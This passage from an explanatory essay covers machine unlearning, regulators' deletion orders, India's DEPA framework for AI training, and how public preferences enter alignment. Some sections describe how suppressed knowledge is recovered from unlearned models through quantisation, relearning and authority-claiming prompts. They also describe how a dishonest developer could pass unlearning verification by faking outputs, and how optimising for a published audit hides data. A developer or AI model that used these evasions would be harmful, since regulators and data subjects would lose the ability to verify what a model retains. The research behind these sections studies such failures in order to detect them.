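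Members could also have tried to buy the company. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, so the winning bid came to less than $3 per user. To match that bid, a cooperative that persuaded one user in ten would have needed about $27 from each, plus money to run the service and deal with its liabilities. But no such cooperative existed, and one would have had only seven weeks between the bankruptcy filing and the auction to recruit them.

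Even a well-funded trustee would have faced a conflict among the members. Some wanted to keep characters they had talked to for years, while others would have wanted every message deleted. A fair trustee might have allowed the transfer for those who chose to stay, deleted everyone else's messages, and barred the new owner from training on the transferred messages without asking. But Character.AI would have had to accept such terms while it was still growing, when it could sign up users one at a time instead.

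## Technical tests of withdrawing data from a trained model

If a trustee had persuaded Character.AI to delete a member's messages, the models already trained on them would have stayed exactly as they were. Consent systems promise that people can withdraw, but for AI training a withdrawal can mean any of these:

- The developer leaves the data out of future training.
- The developer deletes the stored record.
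- The developer removes the data's influence from the models it already has.

Leaving data out of training and deleting records mostly take careful bookkeeping, though a developer can't recall copies that others hold. Removing the data's influence from a trained model is much harder, and nobody has a reliable and affordable way to do this for one person's data in a large model that wasn't designed to allow it.

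### Why influence is hard to remove

Each step of training starts from the weights the previous step produced, so if a patient's record shifts the weights slightly at an early step, it changes the starting point of every later one. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that there is no efficient way to calculate how much a single record contributed to the final weights, so a developer can't simply subtract that contribution. Training also involves chance. Two runs on the same data usually end with different weights, so comparing weights can't show whether a record was included.

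Under Bourtoule and colleagues' strict standard for removal, training on a record and then removing it must produce the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as never using the record. Differential privacy, which limits each person's influence in advance, doesn't meet this standard because the limit is never zero. Retraining from scratch without the record meets it, but *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the energy alone can cost several million dollars, which no developer will spend on each request.

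### Exact removal with separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to meet the standard with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data at random into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. The 20 models then vote on every answer. If someone withdraws their data, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, which is 5 per cent of the system.

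The saving shrinks quickly as withdrawals accumulate. Each withdrawal has a 19 in 20 chance of missing any particular shard. The chance that 50 withdrawals all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so the expected number of affected shards is:

20 × (1 − 0.077) ≈ 18.5

| Withdrawals handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
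| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues put the practical limit at about three withdrawals per shard, after which SISA takes about as much computation as retraining everything. They reduce the computation by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time, and saving a copy of the model's weights before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the withdrawn data was added, which saves up to a third of the work on average for a single withdrawal.

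In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining after eight withdrawals from a dataset of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, it was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 withdrawals, and the right label appeared among the system's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. Accuracy fell this much because each model was trained on too few examples of each kind of object. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public images nearly eliminated that loss, but only the data added afterwards could then be withdrawn quickly.

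Whether 50 withdrawals is a lot depends on the dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that people ask to delete about one in a million data points. At that rate, Revolut would receive 26 requests for its 26 million user records, enough to affect about 15 of 20 shards. A mass withdrawal like the English medical-records opt-out of 2021 would affect every shard.

The calculation also assumes that everything about a person is in one shard, but web pages that mention someone may be spread across many. If 50 such pages were scattered at random, that one person's withdrawal would affect as many shards as the withdrawal of 50 people with one page each. The developer would also have to find all the pages.

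### Approximate unlearning

Because exact methods don't scale to large language models, most researchers work on approximate machine unlearning. They briefly adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. One method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by making the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Other methods treat the unwanted answers as examples of bad output, or scramble the model's internal signals for the topic. Developers usually train on other material at the same time to preserve the model's general ability.

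None of this guarantees that the data is removed from the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2025) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a review of the field, discusses findings that many methods meant to remove information may only suppress it.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of making a model forget facts from Wikidata, a public database, and from the Harry Potter books. The tests used three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers then asked indirect questions, because a model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality, for example, may still name the continent his country is on. They also tried to recover the facts by sampling many answers, repeating key words in the question, and rounding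 the weights so that the model needs less memory (quantisation).

Quantisation is the most worrying of these, because operators often do it just to save money. On the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, it restored 85.7 per cent of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed. Unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding them can cancel the changes.

Other recent tests used different material and attacks. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares a new method, HGU, with three others, using rephrased questions, long conversations and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. The table shows the worst result for each method in the first two studies, and the average in the third:

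| Study | Method | Recovered, or successful attacks | General ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | PALU | 12.9% | 49.9% of the original reasoning score |
| Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 76.3% | 99.2% of the original reasoning score |
| *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* | HGU | 38.4% | 57.7 on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
| *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* | NPO+KL | 53.6% | 55.0 on MMLU |
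| *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* | IDK | 8.79% | 35.12, reduced from a higher score |

The scores aren't comparable between studies, but the methods that resisted recovery best in the first and third studies seriously damaged the model. PALU's resistance also depended on the model, and on Qwen3-14B attacks recovered up to 61.6 per cent of what PALU had suppressed. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which compares ten methods on image-and-text models, also reports trade-offs between forgetting, usefulness and resistance to attack.

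Ordinary tests can miss these failures. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a method called SimNPO scored 0.999 out of 1 for forgetting but leaked information in 74.7 per cent of adversarial attempts on average. The threshold for a leak was low, at 0.2 on a scale where 1 means the whole answer, but one prompt in which the attacker claimed authority recovered a person's birthplace exactly.

The largest audit, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined 398 models released through *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared testing framework. The models were supposed to have forgotten some of a set of invented authors. The researchers looked for signs of each author in a model's intermediate calculations, even when its answers revealed nothing, and compared the results with those from a model that had never seen those authors. They found that 85 per cent of the models retained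 more access to information about those authors than the comparison model did.

Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on a few of the forgotten authors to see whether knowledge of the others returned. They used versions of two methods that had rated as deep deletion on a separate test, and 2.5 per cent of the answers returned with one method and none with the other. With shallow versions of the same methods, 80 and 69.5 per cent returned. The deep version of one method, GradDiff, scored higher on general usefulness than the shallow version. So approximate unlearning can last without ruining the model. But the researchers knew exactly which passages mentioned each invented author. A real person's data, spread through trillions of tokens, would probably be much harder to isolate.

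Some tests may also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, note that retraining can teach a model the information again instead of revealing what it kept. Song and colleagues controlled for this by applying the same retraining to the model that had never seen the authors. The objection doesn't apply to quantisation, since rounding adds no information.

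Ordinary users can't retrain a company's model, but the company might accidentally restore what the model learned from withdrawn data when it retrains the model itself. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites research in which training a model on an unrelated task restored information that unlearning had supposedly removed. A developer that honours a withdrawal would therefore have to test the model again after updating it.

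### Building withdrawal into the model

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping contributions separate from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, describes a language model in which each data owner's contribution is stored in a removable module.

The team first trains a model on public data and gives a copy to each owner. The owner freezes the public part and trains a new module beside it on their own data, which never leaves their computers. Because every module is trained to work with the same frozen model, the team can later combine modules whose owners never shared anything with one another. A component called a router selects which modules process each piece of text. If an owner withdraws, the team removes the owner's module and its router entry, and the rest of the model works without further training.

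Shi and colleagues tested a version with modules for mathematics, computer code and educational text against conventional training on the combined data:

| Training | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, public data and three modules | 47.8 |
| All data together, same amount of computing | 46.3 |
| All data together, twice the computing | 51.5 |

Keeping the data separate lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with the best conventional model, but did not lower it compared with a conventional model trained with the same amount of computing. With seven modules and a wider set of 31 tasks, FlexOlmo scored 52.4, against 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news, but it did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

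A module can be removed without estimating its influence, so this guarantee is much stronger than the one approximate unlearning offers. It doesn't cover copies of the module that others have already downloaded, or other models trained on FlexOlmo's answers. A module can also leak training data before its owner withdraws it. Given the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 per cent of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on them. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data add differential privacy.

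FlexOlmo suits institutions better than individuals because each module needs so much data. Each owner in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens. The mathematics owner had the smallest collection and trained on it three times, so it must have held about 17 billion tokens. Matching that would take 17,000 people, each contributing several novels' worth of text. One person's messages couldn't train a useful module, and a model with millions of modules would be impractical.

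A hospital could contribute a module and later withdraw it, but removing one patient's data would require the hospital to retrain the module. That would still take far less computation than retraining the whole model. A data trust could use the same design to license its members' module for one year and require the developer to remove it when the licence expired. Members would still be acting as a group, so anyone who wanted to leave early would have to wait for the trust to rebuild the module.

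### When regulators order deletion

Regulators have usually taken the blunter approach of ordering companies to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019, when it required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected and anything derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations", according to the law journal Jotwell. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that companies that collect data illegally shouldn't profit from the algorithms they build with it, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Later orders covered Amazon's Ring cameras and an education technology company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

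In Europe, an order to erase a model must be proportionate, which may depend on whether the company could retrain the model instead, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024). One person's objection is therefore unlikely to force the erasure of a general model that millions of people use.

These orders also punish unlawful collection or use. Someone who agreed to training and later changed their mind has a weaker case, because under European and Indian law withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Deletion orders are most useful to people who were never asked for consent. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by the legal scholar Christina Lee, criticises the spread of these orders to cases where the harm comes from how a company uses a model rather than how it got the data.

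Deletion can also come very late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without fining it or accusing Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The order barred OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group from misrepresenting how they handle data (Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection*, 2026). In April, about twelve years after receiving the photos, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted them, and it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them (The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026).

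### Could anyone check?

The OkCupid users have only Clarifai's word that it deleted the models. Checking whether a company has removed data from a model that still exists is even harder. A person could ask a chatbot about themselves, but a refusal might come from a filter that hides the data, and a correct answer might be a guess or come from someone else's web page.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed how a dishonest company could pass more formal tests. In one version of the attack, the company keeps a list of withdrawn records. Whenever a tester submits one, the system returns the kind of answer it gives for records it wasn't trained on, but the model itself doesn't change. The paper's two attacks defeated tests based on outputs about 97 per cent of the time.

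Zhou and colleagues also built a better test, which compares the internal calculations of the original and altered models. It rejected more than 99 per cent of the deceptive submissions and was right about 95 to 99 per cent of the time overall. But they tested it on image classifiers, and it requires running both models and examining their internal calculations. An ordinary user could not do that, though a regulator or an auditor might. The regulator or auditor would also have to confirm that the company uses the same model it submitted.

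*SMS* (2025) proposes preparing a model so that someone who contributed only a few samples can later test whether they were removed. Such methods must be set up before or during training, so they don't help people whose data is in existing models. The audit by Song and colleagues can't certify that an individual fact has been removed. It predicted how much a model would recover overall, but barely beat chance at predicting which facts would return. When the researchers trained models to score well on the audit, the scores improved but the share of recovered answers rose from 28.3 to 38.7 per cent. A regulator that published its exact test might therefore encourage developers to hide data instead of removing it.

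For now, the best evidence that data has been removed is a record of the process, such as audited logs showing that the developer retrained a shard or removed a module. If a consent manager recorded when a person withdrew, the auditor could check the logs against that date.

### Are filters and regular retraining enough?

Some of this effort may be unnecessary. Many people fear that a chatbot will reveal something about them, and a filter can block that without changing the model. *GUARD* (2025) describes a system that checks text as the model writes it, blocks forbidden passages and steers away from close paraphrases. In tests, it preserved the model's general usefulness. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), a filter that replaces answers about a removed subject with a fixed message performed about as well as many unlearning methods that need more computation, when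 the researchers set its sensitivity carefully. Developers also replace their models regularly. If each new model is trained without the data withdrawn since the last one, that data's influence ends when the old model is retired.

*Unlearning Imperative* (2025) accepts that filters are an essential layer of protection but objects that the data's influence stays in the weights. This matters most when the company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. A filter also needs some record of the information it must block, which is awkward if the person asked the company to delete that information. Nor does a filter stop the data from affecting predictions. If a lender trains a credit-scoring model on a shopkeeper's bank statements, the model will never print them, so there is nothing to block, but they still affect how it scores other applicants.

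Retraining is a better option, provided the developer starts from fresh weights. If the developer continues from the old model, or trains the new model on the old model's outputs, some of the withdrawn data's influence may carry over. People also have to wait for the retraining, and companies seldom promise a date for it.

For one person whose data helped train a general chatbot, the best remedy available is probably to filter the model's output now and exclude the data from the next model. One person's data has little effect on such a model beyond any passages it has memorised, and a filter can catch many of those. The argument is much weaker for a model trained on a few thousand patients with a rare disease, because each record matters more and separate shards or modules would be affordable. In either case, a developer could make its promise to exclude the data more useful by saying when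 it will retire the last model trained on it. Customers could then check whether the old model was still on offer, but only an audit could show that the new one had left the data out.

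## India's framework for AI training and the dispute over individual consent

Removing one person's data from a finished model is so difficult that some designers would rather limit its influence before training starts. India's government has proposed a national system that does this. On 30 October 2026, the IT ministry launched a draft *DEPA for AI Training Handbook*, which it prepared with the iSPIRT Foundation, a volunteer-run technology think tank. Banks, hospitals and public agencies would let developers train models on their records without handing the records over. This could protect people from leaks much better than a consent form does. But iSPIRT no longer thinks asking each person is a good enough safeguard for AI training, and in its account of the system, the institutions that hold the data make the decisions.

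### How iSPIRT's position changed

The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) began as a system of individual consent. NITI Aayog's 2020 discussion paper, *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture*, which iSPIRT helped prepare, started from the premise that individuals are "the best judges of the 'right' uses of their personal data". It also suggested that people could agree to contribute data to machine learning models that benefit them. Account aggregators were DEPA's first result.

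The 2020 paper also warned that consent couldn't be the only safeguard, and iSPIRT now quotes this to show that the new framework follows from the old one. That is only partly convincing, because adding safeguards to consent is different from doing without it. In iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, DEPA now has three forms:

| Form | What happens to the data | What the individual decides |
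|---|---|---|
| Account aggregators | A lender or other data user receives a readable copy | Whether to approve each request |
| Private Inferencing | A company runs an existing model on the person's data in a clean room | Whether to approve the use |
| AI Training | Developers train a new model on many people's de-identified records in a clean room | Nothing, unless the law separately requires consent |

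The Handbook justifies the third form by arguing that India has a "Data Deadlock", according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). Institutions keep useful records to themselves because sharing them is risky, they have no trusted way to do it, and the costs often seem to outweigh the benefits. According to the Handbook, the framework could unlock $500 billion of AI-driven value for India's economy by 2030. It also cites a small-business credit shortfall of 20 to 25 trillion rupees, a figure NITI Aayog used in 2020 to argue for sharing data with consent.

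iSPIRT also wants start-ups to be able to compete with the few companies that can afford privacy engineers and custom contracts. It points to a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating agreements and connecting their systems. Standard contracts and shared software would plausibly reduce that cost.

### One training run, step by step

One of the examples in iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* concerns three pharmaceutical companies that have each tested treatments for the same rare disease on a few hundred patients. None has enough data to train a good model of who responds to treatment, and none wants to show its data to the others. They could train one together as follows:

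1. The companies sign electronic contracts, which set out in machine-readable form what each will contribute, how the others may use it and which privacy rules apply. A contract service stores the signed contracts on a ledger designed to prevent later changes and issues receipts, as *Contact Ledger Service* describes.
2. Each company encrypts its trial data and uploads it to a clean room, a sealed computing environment inside a special processor.
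3. The clean room proves what code it is running. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it. A separate service holds the decryption keys and releases them only if the fingerprint matches the approved one. If anyone has changed a line of the code, the fingerprint won't match.
4. The clean room decrypts the data, combines the three datasets and trains the model with differential privacy, which limits each patient's influence on the result.
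5. Only the model and the logs leave the clean room. The authorised developers can decrypt the model, and auditors can check the logs against the contracts.

A clean room would close a serious gap in the account aggregator system, where nobody can see what a lender does with a shopkeeper's bank statements. The lender's engineers couldn't copy her statements into another training set because they would never have access to them.

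iSPIRT promises that "data never changes hands", but in its own example the companies upload their data, and its demonstration software runs on Microsoft's cloud. The data does move, in encrypted form, so a patient's protection depends on who controls the keys and who approves the code. If the reviewers approve code with a flaw that writes patients' records into the logs, the clean room will run it as instructed. Everyone also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from processors of this kind.

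The contract is harder to enforce once the model has left the clean room. A bank could take a model built to predict loan defaults and use it to screen job applicants, and the training logs wouldn't record this. The parties could prevent such misuse by allowing the model to run only in another clean room.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Removing names doesn't make records anonymous. The Handbook states that "simple anonymization won't work", partly because someone can often work out whose record it is. A patient's age and the date of her operation might be enough to identify her record. GovTech Singapore's *Introduction & Core Concepts* mentions real cases of re-identification from health records and credit-card metadata, and notes that the risk grows each time an organisation releases more statistics.

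Differential privacy compares two versions of the same training run, one with a particular patient's data and one without it. The training software adds random noise, so either version could produce many different models, each with some probability. The method satisfies differential privacy if, for any set of possible models S:

Pr(model in S, with her data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, without her data) + δ

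The same must hold with the two versions swapped. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee; smaller values protect people better. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

One patient's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8, apart from δ. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a woman took part in a trial. If δ is small enough to ignore, studying the model could raise that estimate to at most 2.7 per cent at ε = 1, but to as much as 96.8 per cent at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less, so training at ε = 8 may still protect people in practice, even though the mathematical guarantee is very weak.

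To achieve a given ε, the software typically limits how far each record can shift the model's weights at each training step, then adds noise. More noise gives more privacy but makes the model less accurate. Accuracy usually falls most for small groups, because noise that hides one patient also obscures patterns that only a few patients share. This is a problem in the rare-disease example, where each company has only a few hundred patients.

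Each model trained on the same records reveals a little more about the people in them, so all the runs have to share one privacy budget. In the simplest form of accounting, their ε values add up. A hospital with a total budget of 8 might spend it like this:

| Model | ε used | Total so far | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Length of hospital stay | 2 | 3 | 20 |
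| Side effects of drugs | 3 | 6 | 403 |
| Insurance costs | 2 | 8 | 2,981 |

The hospital would then have to turn away the next developer. ICO's *Differential privacy*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, describes the same rule for systems that answer questions about a dataset and stop when the budget runs out. More precise accounting can make room for extra runs, but the hospital still has to ration them. In this example, an insurer used part of the budget that a cancer researcher might have wanted later. The hospital decides how to use the budget, even though the patients bear the risk it measures.

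A hospital's privacy budget also covers only what that hospital does, so if two hospitals hold records on the same patient and each uses a budget of 8, her total could reach 16. A similar problem arises within a single run if the software counts records instead of people. If it applied ε = 2 to each record, a borrower with four records in a combined dataset would have a guarantee of only ε = 8. iSPIRT wants a ledger to record how much of each privacy budget has been used, but this would help only if someone added up the entries for the same person.

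Differential privacy also does not stop a model from learning about groups. If the drug trials show that people with a certain gene respond badly to treatment, an insurer could apply that finding to someone who never took part. Differential privacy guarantees only that the model would have learned roughly the same thing without any one participant.

### What has run so far

The training framework has working demonstrations but apparently no real deployments. In iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the page that accompanies its reference code, iSPIRT describes the code as work in progress that "should not be used in production". The contract service is also an early-stage research project. The page lists five demonstrations:

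| Demonstration | Data providers | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from COVID-19 records | 3 | Yes |
| Outlining brain tumours on scans | 4 | Yes |
| Predicting credit risk | 4 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test | 1 | No |
| MNIST, a standard test with handwritten digits | 1 | No |

The software supports decision trees and fairly small neural networks. iSPIRT lists adapting large language models as a planned feature, so for now the framework is of little use to developers of general chatbots.

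Private Inferencing is further along. A large bank and a financial technology company use it to check whether the company's customers already have accounts at the bank. It ran more than 2 million checks in its first two weeks, and 99 per cent took less than a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that clean rooms can handle large volumes in Indian finance. But answering a yes-or-no question is much simpler than training a model, and these checks don't show whether a model trained with differential privacy is accurate enough to use or whether rival institutions will agree on a contract.

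In one post, iSPIRT describes the infrastructure for both training and inference as "now in place", which is premature for training. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots in finance and health care are still at the planning stage.

### iSPIRT's case against relying on consent

iSPIRT's best evidence comes from a Canadian stroke registry, the subject of a study published in 2004. Hospitals had to get each patient's consent before adding their full records. Even in the registry's second phase, only about half of eligible patients took part. Among those who consented, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of those who didn't.

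If exactly half had consented, the true death rate would have been 14.3 per cent, about twice what the registry showed. A model trained on the registry would have badly underestimated the risk of dying from a stroke. iSPIRT fears a similar problem if poor patients at rural Indian clinics each had to approve a request on a phone before their records could be used to train a tuberculosis model. Many would be missing from the data, and the model might work badly for people like them.

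The registry is strong evidence against requiring individual opt-in for emergency patients. It's weaker evidence that people object to sharing their records, because a severe stroke can leave someone unconscious or unable to speak, and some patients die before anyone can ask them. The bias therefore came at least partly from the difficulty of asking. A bank can easily ask customers who use its app every week, although those who agree might still differ from those who refuse.

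iSPIRT also argues that consent is "permission, not protection". Agreeing to training doesn't protect someone if the model then memorises their phone number. This is correct, and it's a good reason to use clean rooms and differential privacy even when everyone has agreed. But iSPIRT goes too far when it claims that consent gave AI companies "legal immunity", since they still have legal duties to keep data secure and use it only for the stated purpose.

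Protecting people's data also doesn't give anyone permission to use it. A woman who has had a miscarriage might object to an insurer training a pricing model on her hospital records, however unlikely the model is to reveal them. Differential privacy doesn't address her objection, which is to the purpose. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people have an interest in what others build with their data or only in keeping it secret. If secrecy is their only interest, good technology can replace most consent requests. Otherwise, somebody has to ask them or represent them.

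iSPIRT also argues that people can't really withdraw consent after training, because removing one record would mean retraining the model at a cost of millions of dollars. That is true of the largest language models but not of the small models in its own demonstrations, which a developer could retrain cheaply. A better objection is that retraining uses up more of the privacy budget for everyone who stays. Comparing the old model with the new one could also reveal something about the person who left. A developer could reduce both problems by collecting withdrawals and retraining once a year.

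### Who gains control?

The Handbook quickly attracted criticism. iSPIRT, which replied without naming the critics, says they argue that the Handbook overlooks "data principals", Indian law's term for the people the data is about, and benefits only institutions and model builders. They also argue that it offers little new, because Finland and England already have secure environments for research on health records.

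The framework's supporters provide some evidence for the first criticism. Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) lists "institutional control" among the things the framework protects, but not individual control. In the drug example, iSPIRT describes benefits for society, the economy, companies, regulators and auditors, but mentions patients only as people who will get promising treatments sooner. That would benefit them, but it wouldn't give them any influence over the model's purpose or price. In an earlier iSPIRT post, Sharma, Aggarwal and colleagues invited developers to India for its "continental scale data with a lightweight but safe regulatory regime".

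iSPIRT replies that people have even less control now. Developers scrape the web or buy from data brokers, and the people in the data get nothing. On novelty, it compares the framework to a new drug made from known ingredients. Both replies are reasonable as far as they go, but the first compares the framework with the worst alternative. A clean room that also honoured refusals would be better for individuals than either scraping or the framework as iSPIRT describes it.

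A similar dispute in Britain shows that people can support secure environments and still object to how institutions use them. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential, which campaigns on the privacy of medical records, praises research environments that let scientists do ambitious work without breaking promises to patients. But it complains that in AI research "patients' choices are being worked around rather than honoured".

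### A vote, a payment or neither?

iSPIRT's main answer to the charge that individuals lose out is the Data Collaborative, which the Handbook introduces as a new type of organisation. iSPIRT argues that collaboratives would give individuals the collective bargaining power to negotiate fair terms with global AI companies. That sounds like a data trust or cooperative, but iSPIRT's more detailed description is of a broker.

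A Data Collaborative would sign agreements with data providers, prepare their datasets, arrange contracts and clean rooms, and take responsibility for compliance. It would collect payments from developers, cover its costs and pass the rest to the providers, which in most of iSPIRT's examples are companies and hospitals. iSPIRT expects most collaboratives to be for-profit businesses. Its description does not give patients membership, a vote or a right to remove the managers. A collaborative would be "neutral" between the parties, unlike a trustee, who must put the contributors first.

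Without a vote, patients would have no bargaining power of their own, because the hospital decides whether to sign. The collaborative would also lose income whenever it turned down a developer, so it would have a financial reason to approve doubtful projects.

The framework allows payment to individuals but does not require it. iSPIRT writes that it could support royalties, shared ownership of models, and early access to treatments for the communities whose data trained the models. The sums would probably be small, since iSPIRT puts the value of one more person's data at close to zero. For example, if a developer paid 100 million rupees to train on the records of 500,000 patients, the collaborative kept a fifth, and the hospitals passed on half of the rest, each patient would get 80 rupees, less than a dollar. Most patients would probably gain more from a say in which projects the hospital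 accepts.

People could get a vote through community cooperatives, which iSPIRT mentions among the organisations that might hold data. A patients' cooperative could join as a data provider, let its members vote on each contract and reject those they voted down. However, the members' influence would depend on the cooperative's own rules, and they would first have to get their records from the hospital.

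### How the framework fits India's data protection law

The Handbook is a draft for discussion and can't change the DPDP Act's consent requirement, which takes effect in May 2027. iSPIRT accepts that consent remains necessary "where it is legally required". The dispute is therefore partly about how often the law will require consent.

The Act covers only data about identifiable people. The framework uses de-identified records, but it is hard to argue that removing names takes them outside the Act, because the Handbook itself warns about re-identification. If a hospital can still connect a record to a patient, it is presumably processing personal data when it prepares, encrypts and uploads that record. It is easier to argue that the finished model is anonymous, provided ε is small.

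A clean room may not remove a company's legal duties either. iSPIRT suggests that a bank using Private Inferencing avoids much of the work of managing consent because it never sees the customer's data. But under the Act, the main duties fall on whoever decides the purpose and means of processing. A bank that chooses to run a check on someone arguably decides both, even if it sees only the result.

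The drug example shows the difficulty most clearly. iSPIRT presents the framework as the solution for patients who consented only to the company that ran their trial, many of whom can no longer be reached. Differential privacy can reduce the risk to those patients, but it can't extend their consent to a purpose they never approved. The companies would need another legal ground, most likely the Act's exemption for research, which might well cover a model of how patients respond to treatment if the data weren't used to make decisions about those particular patients. A bank training a commercial credit-scoring model would have a weaker claim to the exemption and should expect to ask its customers for consent.

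To avoid these questions, the government could exempt the framework's participants by notification. Singh (2026), in *The consent that was not*, argues that the Act already has so many exceptions to consent that consent may no longer be the rule. Singh wrote before the Handbook appeared, but the argument would apply to such an exemption. In *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 case that recognised privacy as a fundamental right, India's Supreme Court held that restrictions on privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The government could point to clean rooms to argue that the harm to patients was small, but would find it harder to explain why patients at public hospitals couldn't at least opt out.

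### Could the clean room honour an opt-out?

An opt-out would avoid most of the bias that iSPIRT fears. Suppose the true death rate in a stroke registry is 14.3 per cent and 5 per cent of patients opt out. Even if 21.7 per cent of those patients died, as among the Canadians who didn't consent, the death rate in the remaining records would be 13.9 per cent. The registry would understate the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points if patients had to opt in and only the lower-risk half did so. Opt-outs would matter more in a rare-disease dataset, where a few missing patients could change the results.

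The technology would make such a rule easier to enforce. Before encrypting its records, a hospital could remove those of patients who had refused AI training, or refused it for commercial purposes. The electronic contract could require this, and the clean room could compare the records with a coded list of refusals before training starts. An auditor could use the logs to confirm whether the check had run.

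The choice would mean little unless hospitals told patients about it. Few people use opt-outs they have to find themselves, and a patient at a rural clinic is less likely than most to know that a training framework exists. A clerk could ask at registration, when the hospital already records the patient's details, and someone admitted in an emergency could decide later, before the next training run.

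## Whether consent systems could collect people's values for AI alignment

A hospital can ask a patient whether developers may use her records to train AI, but her answer won't show developers how a medical chatbot should behave, such as whether it should give a frank prognosis when a user asks for one. That question is part of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values. Several projects have asked the public such questions and used the answers to train or guide models. None appears to have worked through an account aggregator, a consent manager or a data trust, although an intermediary could fix some of the projects' weaknesses.

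### How people's preferences enter training now

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

Pr(a person prefers A to B) = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

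If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward model extends the judgements of a few raters to all users, and to prompts and answers that nobody has rated.

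Developers also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI model chooses between two answers by applying a principle such as "choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace many of those made by people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but not the choices of thousands of crowdworkers. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

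An intermediary could supply either comparisons or principles. It is hard to predict which would matter more because, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), outsiders don't know how developers of the latest models balance human and AI judgements.

### Permission and preference

Consent systems record whether people allow their data to be used, which is different from how they want a model to behave. These records can easily be mistaken for evidence of what people value.

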